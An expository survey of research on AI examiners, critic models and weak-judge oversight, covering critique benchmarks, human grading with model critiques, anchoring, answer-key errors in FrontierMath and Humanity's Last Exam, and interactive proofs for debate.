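Yu and colleagues fix the random seed and turn off random sampling so that others can reproduce an interview exactly. Different examinees can still get different questions, but the scoring gives less weight to later rounds, when the conversations have had more time to diverge. Round i of n has weight e^(−i/n), so in a five-round interview the first round counts 2.2 times as much as the last.

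Shi and colleagues see an advantage in giving models different questions, because a test that is far too hard shows that a weak model fails but not what it knows. Their examiner awards 1 point for a correct easy answer, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one. It asks an easy question next if the model's average is 0.5 or less, a hard one if the average is above 1, and a medium one otherwise. A model that gets two of three medium questions right averages 1, so its next question is medium again. The weights are meant to make different exams comparable, but that depends on the examiner giving every model "hard" questions of equal difficulty.

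Scores can also change when the same model sits the interview again. Kim and colleagues repeated their interviews five times and measured the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points:

| | First answer | Third answer | Fifth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthQA | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MATH, all problems | 3.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| MATH, harder problems | 5.3 | 12.8 | 13.3 |

They conclude that the method is stable except on harder mathematics. But after two rounds of feedback, Llama 3.1 70B leads Qwen by 7 points, which is not much larger than the standard deviation for MATH at that stage, so another run might reverse their order.

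Changing the examiner can affect scores even more. When Bai and colleagues had four models examine one another, Claude gave full marks to 41% or 42% of each model's answers, while the other three examiners gave full marks to between 92% and 100%. Each examiner wrote its own questions, so the gap may reflect harder questions as well as stricter grading. Yu and colleagues kept the questioner fixed and changed only the grader. GPT-4 gave Llama 2 7B 74.4 and Claude 3 Opus gave it 91.0, although both graders ranked the three models in the same order. Scores from different examiners are therefore not comparable, even when the rankings agree.

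### Hints that give the answer away

An examiner that has the answer can reveal it in its feedback. Rontogiannis and colleagues ask their examiner for minimal hints, but one hint in their published examples is much more detailed. OpenAI's o3-mini had written a program that failed to load a set of product reviews in the required way. The examiner named the file to change, the function to use, the dataset and its exact configuration. Success after such a hint mainly shows that the model can follow instructions.

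Shi and colleagues told their examiner to write suggestions without stating the correct answers, and then asked the examinee the same questions again. On medical exam questions, the accuracy of the small model GLM4-Flash rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. Suggestions written without the interview raised it to 86.5%, so the interview accounted for about half of the gain. But the examiner knew which answers were wrong, and its suggestions could point to the right ones even without giving them.

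*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam for students in which the interviewer never sees the reference answers. A hidden evaluator has the answers and sends the interviewer only general guidance, such as a suggestion to ask for more detail. Students get full credit for what they volunteer and partial credit for what they say only after a specific question. A review of transcripts from a small class showed that the grading still needed work to ensure that it credited only the students' own ideas.

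### What the examiner fails to notice

An examiner can be unreliable even when it has the reference solution. Kim and colleagues checked samples of feedback by hand and judged 85.8% of GPT-4o's to be sound, compared with 73.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o sometimes criticised correct work, repeated itself or treated the reference solution as the only valid one.

In the interview about the missing-numbers problem, GPT-4o asked Llama how it had solved for the three unknowns. Llama simplified 234/52 to 9/4 instead of 9/2, then reached the right result through a second error, taking the square root of 32 to be 4. GPT-4o missed both errors and criticised a doubling step that was not in the explanation. Llama repeated both errors in its revised version.

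More turns may not help, because the errors tend to occur in the same interviews. If they were independent, the share of interviews with entirely sound feedback would drop by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third. It dropped by only 1.6% and 4%, so an examiner's first judgment of an answer, whether right or wrong, will probably persist in later turns.

The designers have tried to make up for gaps in the examiner's knowledge. Bai and colleagues combine several examiners, Shi and colleagues supply reference texts, and Yu and colleagues discard opening questions that the examiner gets wrong. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their examiner may be unreliable when the examinee is more advanced.

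## Measuring how well models find errors

Examiner models can miss errors even when given the reference solution. Critique and debate can fail in the same way, because the models can't tell the judge about a flaw that none of them has found. Researchers therefore test error-finding separately, usually by giving a model answers with known flaws. They still have to decide what counts as finding an error, since a model can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason.

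### Detecting a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They also compared three abilities of a model: generating an answer, telling good answers from bad ones (discrimination), and stating the flaw in an answer (critique). In one example, a model had to describe the setting of a story about a King Steve and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. Discrimination only requires the model to judge that this answer has a flaw, while critique requires it to state that the story is set in a video game, Minecraft.

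The researchers put the abilities on one scale by measuring how much discrimination and critique could improve the model's own answers. The score for generation is the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and picks the one it considers less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticises both answers. A person or a program with the correct solution then decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen.

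Suppose a model is right half the time, and its two attempts are independent. Both are right in 25% of cases, and exactly one is right in 50%. If choosing by discrimination gives the right answer in 80% of these mixed pairs, accuracy rises to 25 + 40 = 65%. If choosing by critiques gives the right answer in only 60% of them, accuracy rises to 55%. The ten-point gap suggests that the model can tell that some answers are wrong without putting the flaw into words, which is little help to a judge who cannot check the answers.

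Saunders and colleagues found a gap of this kind on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique in 3-SAT points out a clause that fails. For example, "not g, or f, or a" fails if g is true and f and a are false. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. On addition and on multiple-choice reading questions, the gap was negative because critiques improved the answers more than discrimination did.

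The gap also reflects factors other than unspoken knowledge. A model might reject a summary because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without noticing anything wrong in this one, which would widen the gap. Outside checking narrows the gap because it helps the critique score but not discrimination. A model can allege a flaw it is unsure of, and the checker discards the allegation if it is false.

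### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The easiest way to grade a critique is to check its verdict and ignore its reasoning. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks that work this way, both called CriticBench. The critic analyses a solution and calls it correct or wrong, and the critique counts as good if that verdict matches the answer key.

To see what this rule lets through, Tang and colleagues had graduate students read Qwen2.5-72B's critiques of solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives shares of all critiques.

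| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Bad critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Almost a third of the critiques with the right verdict were bad. Some condemned a wrong solution but missed the real error, and others approved a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong. Of all the bad critiques, 86% passed the CriticBench test. (The paper's text says about 30%, which is the share of critiques that were bad.)

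The true share of bad critiques is probably higher. The students were told to label a critique that reached the wrong verdict as bad only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution therefore counted as good, which helps explain the 14.6%.

RealCritic has the critic correct the solution after criticising it, and gives credit only if the corrected solution reaches the right final answer. One of its examples starts with this equation:

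(x − 1)(x − 2)···(x − 2016) = (x − 1)(x − 2)···(x − 2016)

The task is to erase as few factors as possible so that each side keeps at least one and the equation has no real solution. If a factor such as (x − 5) stays on both sides, then x = 5 is a solution because it makes both sides zero. At least one copy of each factor must therefore go, which takes 2016 erasures, and 2016 are enough. In a version with four factors on each side, four erasures can leave (x − 1)(x − 4) = (x − 2)(x − 3), which has no solution because the right side is always larger by 2.

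The solution under review gave the answer 1008. The critic called it incorrect, placed the error in the second step, and gave 2 as the corrected answer. That is even further off, since two erasures leave at least 2014 factors on each side. When told to reconsider, the critic repeated both judgments but changed its corrected answer to 2016. Both critiques pass under CriticBench's rule because the solution was wrong, but only the second passes under RealCritic's rule because its corrected answer is right.

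However, RealCritic's rule also rewards skill at solving problems. A critic may find the flaw and then make a mistake in the correction, or it may write a vague critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues checked 100 critiques by hand and found that 98 followed the required format of criticising first and correcting afterwards, but this doesn't show that the criticism contributed to the correction.

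The rule does penalise a critic for making correct solutions wrong. About half of the benchmark's solutions were already correct, so a critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. The six models tested, all from 2024, averaged between 55.1% (GPT-4o) and 65.6% (o1-mini) over eight sets of questions. On graduate-level science questions, all six made the solutions worse overall, scoring below 50%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8%.

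### Comparing the stated error with an expert's

A more direct test compares the flaw a model names with the one an expert has marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of solutions and arguments, with and without flaws, for this purpose.

| Set | Subjects | Size | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, physics, engineering, computing, finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 inserted them and the researchers revised them |
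| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and experts made most of them subtler |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 319 questions, 222 considered reliable | GPT-4 made them when answering |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into about half the programs |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made them when arguing for assigned answers |

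For each solution, the model under test gave a verdict and named any error it found. Another model then compared this error with the expert's description. These are the results for GPQA Diamond Plus, in percent:

| | Accepts correct solutions | Rejects flawed solutions | Names the expert's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1 | 92.1 | 65.4 |
| o3-mini | 55.5 | 95.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 74.9 | 41.0 |
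| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 68.1 | 31.4 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini have almost the same F1 scores for their verdicts, 0.691 and 0.695, but o3-mini named the right error far more often. It rejected many more flawed solutions than GPT-4o, but also more correct ones, and the two differences nearly cancel out in F1. Even o3-mini named the error that the experts had identified in only about two thirds of the flawed solutions it rejected. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because it can be unclear where a solution first goes wrong. A model that received both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the experts about the first error only 73.8% of the time.

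Recchia and colleagues intended these sets partly to help choose a weak enough judge for oversight experiments. Llama 3.3 70B was often the weakest model. On the medical questions, it identified 5.0% of the errors, while GPT-4o identified 30.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54.4% and o3-mini 66.2%. Llama could therefore serve as the weak judge of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in medicine, with the experts' notes as ground truth.

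The ranking depends on the subject, though. In law, o3-mini did poorly and the Claude models did best, and in Lojban all the models fell well short of the human experts. Experimenters therefore have to measure the gap in the subject they are using, and measure it again for newer models.

The hardest test used critiques that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. In 23.6% of cases, the best model, o3-mini, identified the flaw that a human annotator had described. Other programmers did so in 26.4%.

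### Planted and natural errors

A planted error is one that someone inserts on purpose, and a natural error is one that an author makes by accident. If researchers plant an error in a solution they know to be correct, they know exactly where it is and that the rest is sound. This lets them count missed errors, where a model accepts flawed work, and false alarms, where it rejects sound work.

But planted errors can be unnatural ones that would not arise in practice, as the K2 Team (2026) warns in *K2-Horizon*, a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. A planted error may also clash with the correct text around it, whereas a writer who makes a real error usually goes on to build on it.

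Natural errors are more realistic, but someone has to find them first. The K2 Team's benchmark, MathErrataBench, takes most of its errors from corrections that mathematicians made in later versions of their own preprints. In one theorem, for example, the approximation error was supposed to shrink with the fourth power of the step size h, but working out the formula gives only the third power, so halving h divides the error by 8 instead of 16.

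A list made this way contains only errors that somebody noticed. If a model reports an error that is not on the list, the report may be a false alarm or a real error that nobody had noticed. MathErrataBench therefore does not penalise extra reports, so it cannot measure false alarms.

*FindTheFlaws* contains both kinds of error, but in different subjects, so its scores cannot show which kind is easier to find. It also selected some of its errors to be difficult, using planted Python bugs that GPT-4 had failed to detect and medical questions chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Scores on such sets may be lower than they would be on ordinary work.

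### Checking proofs in 2026

Three tests from 2026 measure how well more recent models check mathematics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, from April, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems, using proofs that human experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over three prompts, the scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting.

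The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When one prompt required models to check each step strictly, most missed almost no errors. But they also rejected so many correct proofs that the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, fell by about 27 points.

Naik and colleagues also looked at how a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, missed errors. Sometimes it repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Other times it supplied a missing justification itself without reporting the gap. One of their new prompts used this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if any repair was needed.

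Twelve such prompts together found 137 of 140 errors in the proofs used to develop the prompts, while the strictest prompt alone found 108. However, rejecting a proof whenever any prompt objects would also reject many correct proofs. If each of the twelve prompts independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, together they would reject 72%. The researchers therefore developed a second set of prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of twelve runs approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

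*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested eleven models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts had marked the errors and separated those that invalidate a proof from those that a small correction can fix. The benchmark scores models first on their verdicts alone, then on whether their verdicts are correct and their reasons also agree with the experts'. The table gives percentages for four of the models. GPT-5.5 was on its extra-high reasoning setting.

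| | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The overall score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for valid proofs and the rejection rate for flawed ones. GPT-5.5's score falls from 76.0 to 64.9 when its reasons are also scored, just behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely raised a false alarm but accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 had the opposite fault, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of its 95 false alarms to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation.

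A model that can write good proofs is not always good at checking them. On 31 problems used for both tasks, models' scores for writing proofs correlated strongly with their ability to reject flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but only weakly with their overall scores for checking (0.21). GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many in other proofs.

By November, the K2 Team could test newer models on MathErrataBench, which has 717 errors in 200 preprints, mostly on numerical analysis. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 54.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 53.8% and GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights, 51.5%. Astra also found 45 of the 47 most serious errors, but it found every listed error in only 46% of the papers.

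Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, and the scoring did not penalize extra reports. Its roughly 3,000 reports covered 555 of the listed errors. Nobody knows how many of the remaining reports were false alarms, so Astra's lead as a reviewer may be smaller than its lead in finding errors. The average model found 50% of the errors in formal results but only 35% of the claims in the surrounding text that went beyond what the paper had shown.

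### Why most alarms can be false

The number of false alarms a judge must deal with depends on how much of the material is flawed. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones. If it checked 1,000 proofs at those rates, and 50 of them were flawed, it would reject about 37 flawed proofs and 200 valid ones.

| | GPT-5.5 accepts | GPT-5.5 rejects |
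|---|---|---|
| 950 valid proofs | 750 | 200 |
| 50 flawed proofs | 13 | 37 |

Of its 237 alarms, 200 are false, or about 85%. The model is no worse at checking than it was in the test, but there are now 19 valid proofs for every flawed one. More generally, if a share p of the proofs is flawed, the critic rejects a share d of the flawed proofs and a share f of the valid ones, then

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pd)

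The same model's alarms are false 22% of the time when half the proofs are flawed, 54% when a fifth are, and 97% when one in a hundred is. So a critic can do well on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad answers and still raise mostly false alarms in use, if bad answers are rarer there. Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, so a critic might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary ones.

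Even a critic whose alarms are mostly false can save a judge work. Checking an alleged flaw takes half an hour and reading a full proof takes nearly seventeen hours, so the judge can check all 237 alarms in about 120 hours, compared with more than 16,000 hours to read all 1,000 proofs. The judge would still miss the 13 flawed proofs that the critic accepted, but these make up less than 2% of the accepted proofs, compared with 5% flawed among the original 1,000.

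This calculation assumes that the critic names the right flaw. GPT-5.5 rejected only 55.1% of flawed proofs for the right reasons, or about 28 of the 50. It would reject another nine for the wrong reasons, and a judge who examined only the alleged flaw might find nothing wrong and accept those proofs. The number of flawed proofs that get through would then rise from 13 to 22.

Having a second check confirm each rejection can reduce false alarms, but it also lets more errors through. If two checks had GPT-5.5's error rates but made their mistakes independently, and the judge looked only at proofs that both rejected, false alarms would fall from 200 to about 42. The number of flawed proofs caught would also fall, from 37 to 27. In practice, the two checks will often make the same mistakes, especially if the same model runs both, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

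## Whether written critiques help human graders

Researchers have also run experiments in which some people grade answers with a model's critiques and others grade alone, because testing how well a critic finds errors does not show whether its comments help a person grade.

### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked human graders to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a text of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, and the graders read only as much of the text as they needed. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, either doing their best or deliberately planting a flaw that was hard to notice.

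One person graded each summary without critiques, and another graded it with up to eight, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were. The second person could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

Graders who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries rather than 54%, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but graders also found more serious ones. The critiques changed people's opinions, but it is unclear whether the new opinions were more accurate, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these summaries.

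The misleading summaries allowed a better test because their writers had recorded the flaws they planted. These writers also judged whether each flaw the graders listed was valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The 18-point gain on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The paper reports that graders found the flaws 50% more often, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a 67% increase. Even with help, the graders missed more than half of the planted flaws.

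With critiques, graders listed more flaws in total while the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid flaws rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Graders also took slightly longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

The critic was trained on critiques by the same group of graders, so its criteria for a flaw were much like theirs. Saunders and colleagues say the critiques made their graders more careful. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about critics with more expertise than the people they help.

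### CriticGPT and code review

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques of computer programs. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, on people's ratings of critiques. Most of these critiques were of programs in which contractors had planted bugs. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review.

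One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". A model's program checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass. That is a serious security hole, and a grader can confirm it in seconds. In the same review, CriticGPT objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated some of the other problems it raised.

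Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. These are the results for natural bugs that a person had already caught:

| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

On planted bugs, the contractors preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people wrote shorter reviews. They also think the reviewers sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and that some bugs were hard to find.

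CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did, though CriticGPT was better than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT did both less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people alone. They started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often, so they mainly filtered its comments. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and considerably more thorough than those of people working alone.

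The filtering did not make the reviews more popular overall. CriticGPT alone beat unassisted people slightly more often than people using it did. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these two results imply that CriticGPT would win about 53% of comparisons against a person using it.

A critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which included a bonus for each passage of code criticised. A bigger bonus led to longer critiques. The researchers did not know which balance would help graders most. Checking an invented bug takes the grader time, and a grader who believes one may mark down a correct program they would have accepted on their own.

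The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without this selection step, on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first reviewer had rated flawless.

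The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. Some reviewers may also have believed a false objection. In about three quarters of the cases, the objection did not substantially change the rating.

### Better critiques without better verdicts

Graders can like a critique that doesn't help them reach the right verdict. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no description of a known bug to refer to.

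McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques help people reach the right verdict, in an experiment described in their appendix. Contractors saw two programs for the same competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

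The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They sampled many programs to get a correct solution to each hard problem, but gave the critic, which was an early version, only one attempt at each program, and it could not find the bugs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger critic could do, but it is the only part of these two studies that counted correct verdicts. Saunders and colleagues also started by having people compare answers, but found that harder to work with and switched to listing flaws.

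### Agreeing with the model

The models in both studies are long obsolete, and today's critic models find much subtler errors. But a better critic does not necessarily make people better at rejecting its mistakes. More recent studies cover teachers and peer reviewers, who have to give a grade as well as find flaws.

*Exposía* (2026) includes instructors' grades for students' research proposals. Some instructors saw a model's scores, reasons and draft feedback already filled in, and could change them. Others graded alone, without seeing the scores the same model produced. Instructors who saw the model's scores kept 88% of them, but those who graded alone still gave the same score as the model 77% of the time.

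Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. But seeing the model's scores reduced disagreement between instructors and the model from 23% of scores to 12%. In some of these cases the model may have corrected an instructor's mistake, and in others the instructor may have accepted a mistake by the model. Without known correct grades, nobody can say which was more common. The instructors also submitted 39% of the written reasons exactly as the model had worded them.

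Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a judgment one has already seen. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from five points to one.

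With so few people, this could be due to chance. If the effect is real, though, it weakens the usual reason for having several reviewers. Four people who rely on the same critique may all miss whatever it leaves out, and their agreement will make the verdict look more certain than it is.

Disagreement with a model can also prompt a grader to recheck their own judgment. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, where teaching assistants wrote feedback with the help of AI suggestions. The assistants said that the suggestions helped them catch mistakes they had overlooked, and that they rechecked their judgments when the AI disagreed. They also noticed that the AI tended to be stricter than they were. The software did not adopt any suggestion by default, so graders had to act to accept one, which may reduce anchoring.

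*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed opinions in a survey about a trial of AI reviews at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Respondents praised the AI for flagging technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained that it misread papers and got facts wrong. Surveys like these show that critiques can catch additional errors, but can't measure how many remain, because people can't report errors that both they and the AI missed.

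### The FrontierMath review

Anchoring should matter less when an expert can settle whether an alleged error is real by redoing a calculation, as is often possible with the answer key of a mathematics benchmark. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has several hundred unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

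Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI used it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it used 10% as a cautious estimate.

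These estimates were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch added a notice to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review, which was still under way, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

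| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final error rate is six to eight times the estimates from the original reviews. Part of the gap may come from problems that Epoch added after the 2024 sample, or from a different idea of what counts as an error. But a second review counts only the errors that the reviewer notices. If reviewers notice one error in eight, a benchmark with errors in 40% of its problems will appear to have errors in 5%.

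A third of 350 is about 117 problems, and Epoch eventually changed 147. Either the AI-assisted review raised more flags after the notice, or people found errors that it had missed. In its announcements, Epoch doesn't distinguish between the two or report how many flags the human reviewers rejected. The review therefore shows that AI can help find many real errors, but not how much time people spent on false alarms.

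### How a wrong key changes the scores

When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Suppose that a share e of the problems have errors of this kind, and that the errors are as common in easy problems as in hard ones. A model that can solve a share t of the problems will then score about

(1 − e) × t

With errors in 38% of Tier 4 problems, a model that can solve 88% of them would score about 55%. Every model loses the same proportion of its score, so the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink.

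According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the models ranked similarly on the corrected version, but all scored higher. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. A month earlier, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had reported that Google's system of that name set a record on the old Tier 4 by solving 23 of 48 problems, or 48%.

By the formula above, 48% on the old version would correspond to about 77% on the new one, so the forty-point difference overstates the improvement over that month. This is a rough estimate, because some of the errors may not have prevented a correct answer from getting credit.

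The errors also made the benchmark look harder than it was. In October 2025, Epoch AI collected 127 runs by various models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. It estimated that many more runs of the same models would still solve less than 70% in total. The later review left 57% of the original problems in those tiers unchanged. The match is partly a coincidence, since models can give the same wrong answer as the key. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models probably had a wrong answer in the key.

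### Why difficult benchmarks collect errors

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects, had a similar problem. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, and released a smaller set of checked questions.

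One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the noble gases on Earth leave it out.

The benchmark's developers then had experts check a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They put the rate of disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. In subjects where experts disagree, the error rate depends on how many must object before an answer is counted as wrong.

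Selecting questions for difficulty also favours errors. The developers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could answer. A question with a wrong official answer tends to pass this filter, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 100 of them with wrong answers, and that models can solve 70% of the other 900. The filter leaves 270 sound questions and nearly all of the 100 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 10% to about 27%. The expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, so they could not be expected to remove most of these errors.

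Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, used a milder form of the same test. They collected 100 research-level mathematics questions from 49 mathematicians, accepting a question only if at most three of five models gave the official answer. An AI review then flagged 16 possible problems, which the organisers discussed with the mathematicians who had written the questions. The mathematicians revised 12 of the flagged questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed another three.

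### What remains after an audit

Once an expert has confirmed an error, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model first suspected it. But an unflagged question may still contain an error. In Leipzig, the authors corrected four more answers after the AI review, when they compared their solutions with those of stronger models. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth matched neither the model's answer nor the original, so in that case the author had not simply deferred to the model.

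An audit gives a minimum number of errors. To estimate how many are left, experts can check a random sample of the questions that nobody flagged. Suppose 200 questions have no flags, and experts solve 40 of them from scratch and find two errors. That suggests an error rate of 5%, or about ten errors among the 200, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 17%. It could be even higher if the experts miss some errors.

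Comparing models' answers with the key, as in Leipzig, can also make corrected scores too high. The comparison exposes an error in the key only when the model gives a different answer. Suppose a model correctly solves 86 of 100 questions. The key is wrong on eight of these, so the model gets credit for only 78. On two of the other 14 questions, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, which brings its score to 80. An audit that looks only at disagreements would fix the eight wrong keys and raise the score to 88, two more than the model solved correctly. To find the other two errors, someone would have to check questions that the model appeared to get right.

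## What interactive proofs promise for debate

An audit can find errors, but it cannot guarantee that none remain. The goal of debate theory is to find rules under which a weak judge provably reaches the right verdict. The theory builds on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

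An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. Repeating the proof makes that probability smaller. If a false claim passes one run a third of the time, it passes all of ten independent runs about once in 59,000 attempts.

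### One prover and random questions

In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how random questions can expose lies about enormous calculations. Shamir used their method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For example, a computer that tries every setting of 100 on-off switches must go through about 10³⁰ settings, but it only needs to remember the current setting and a running count.

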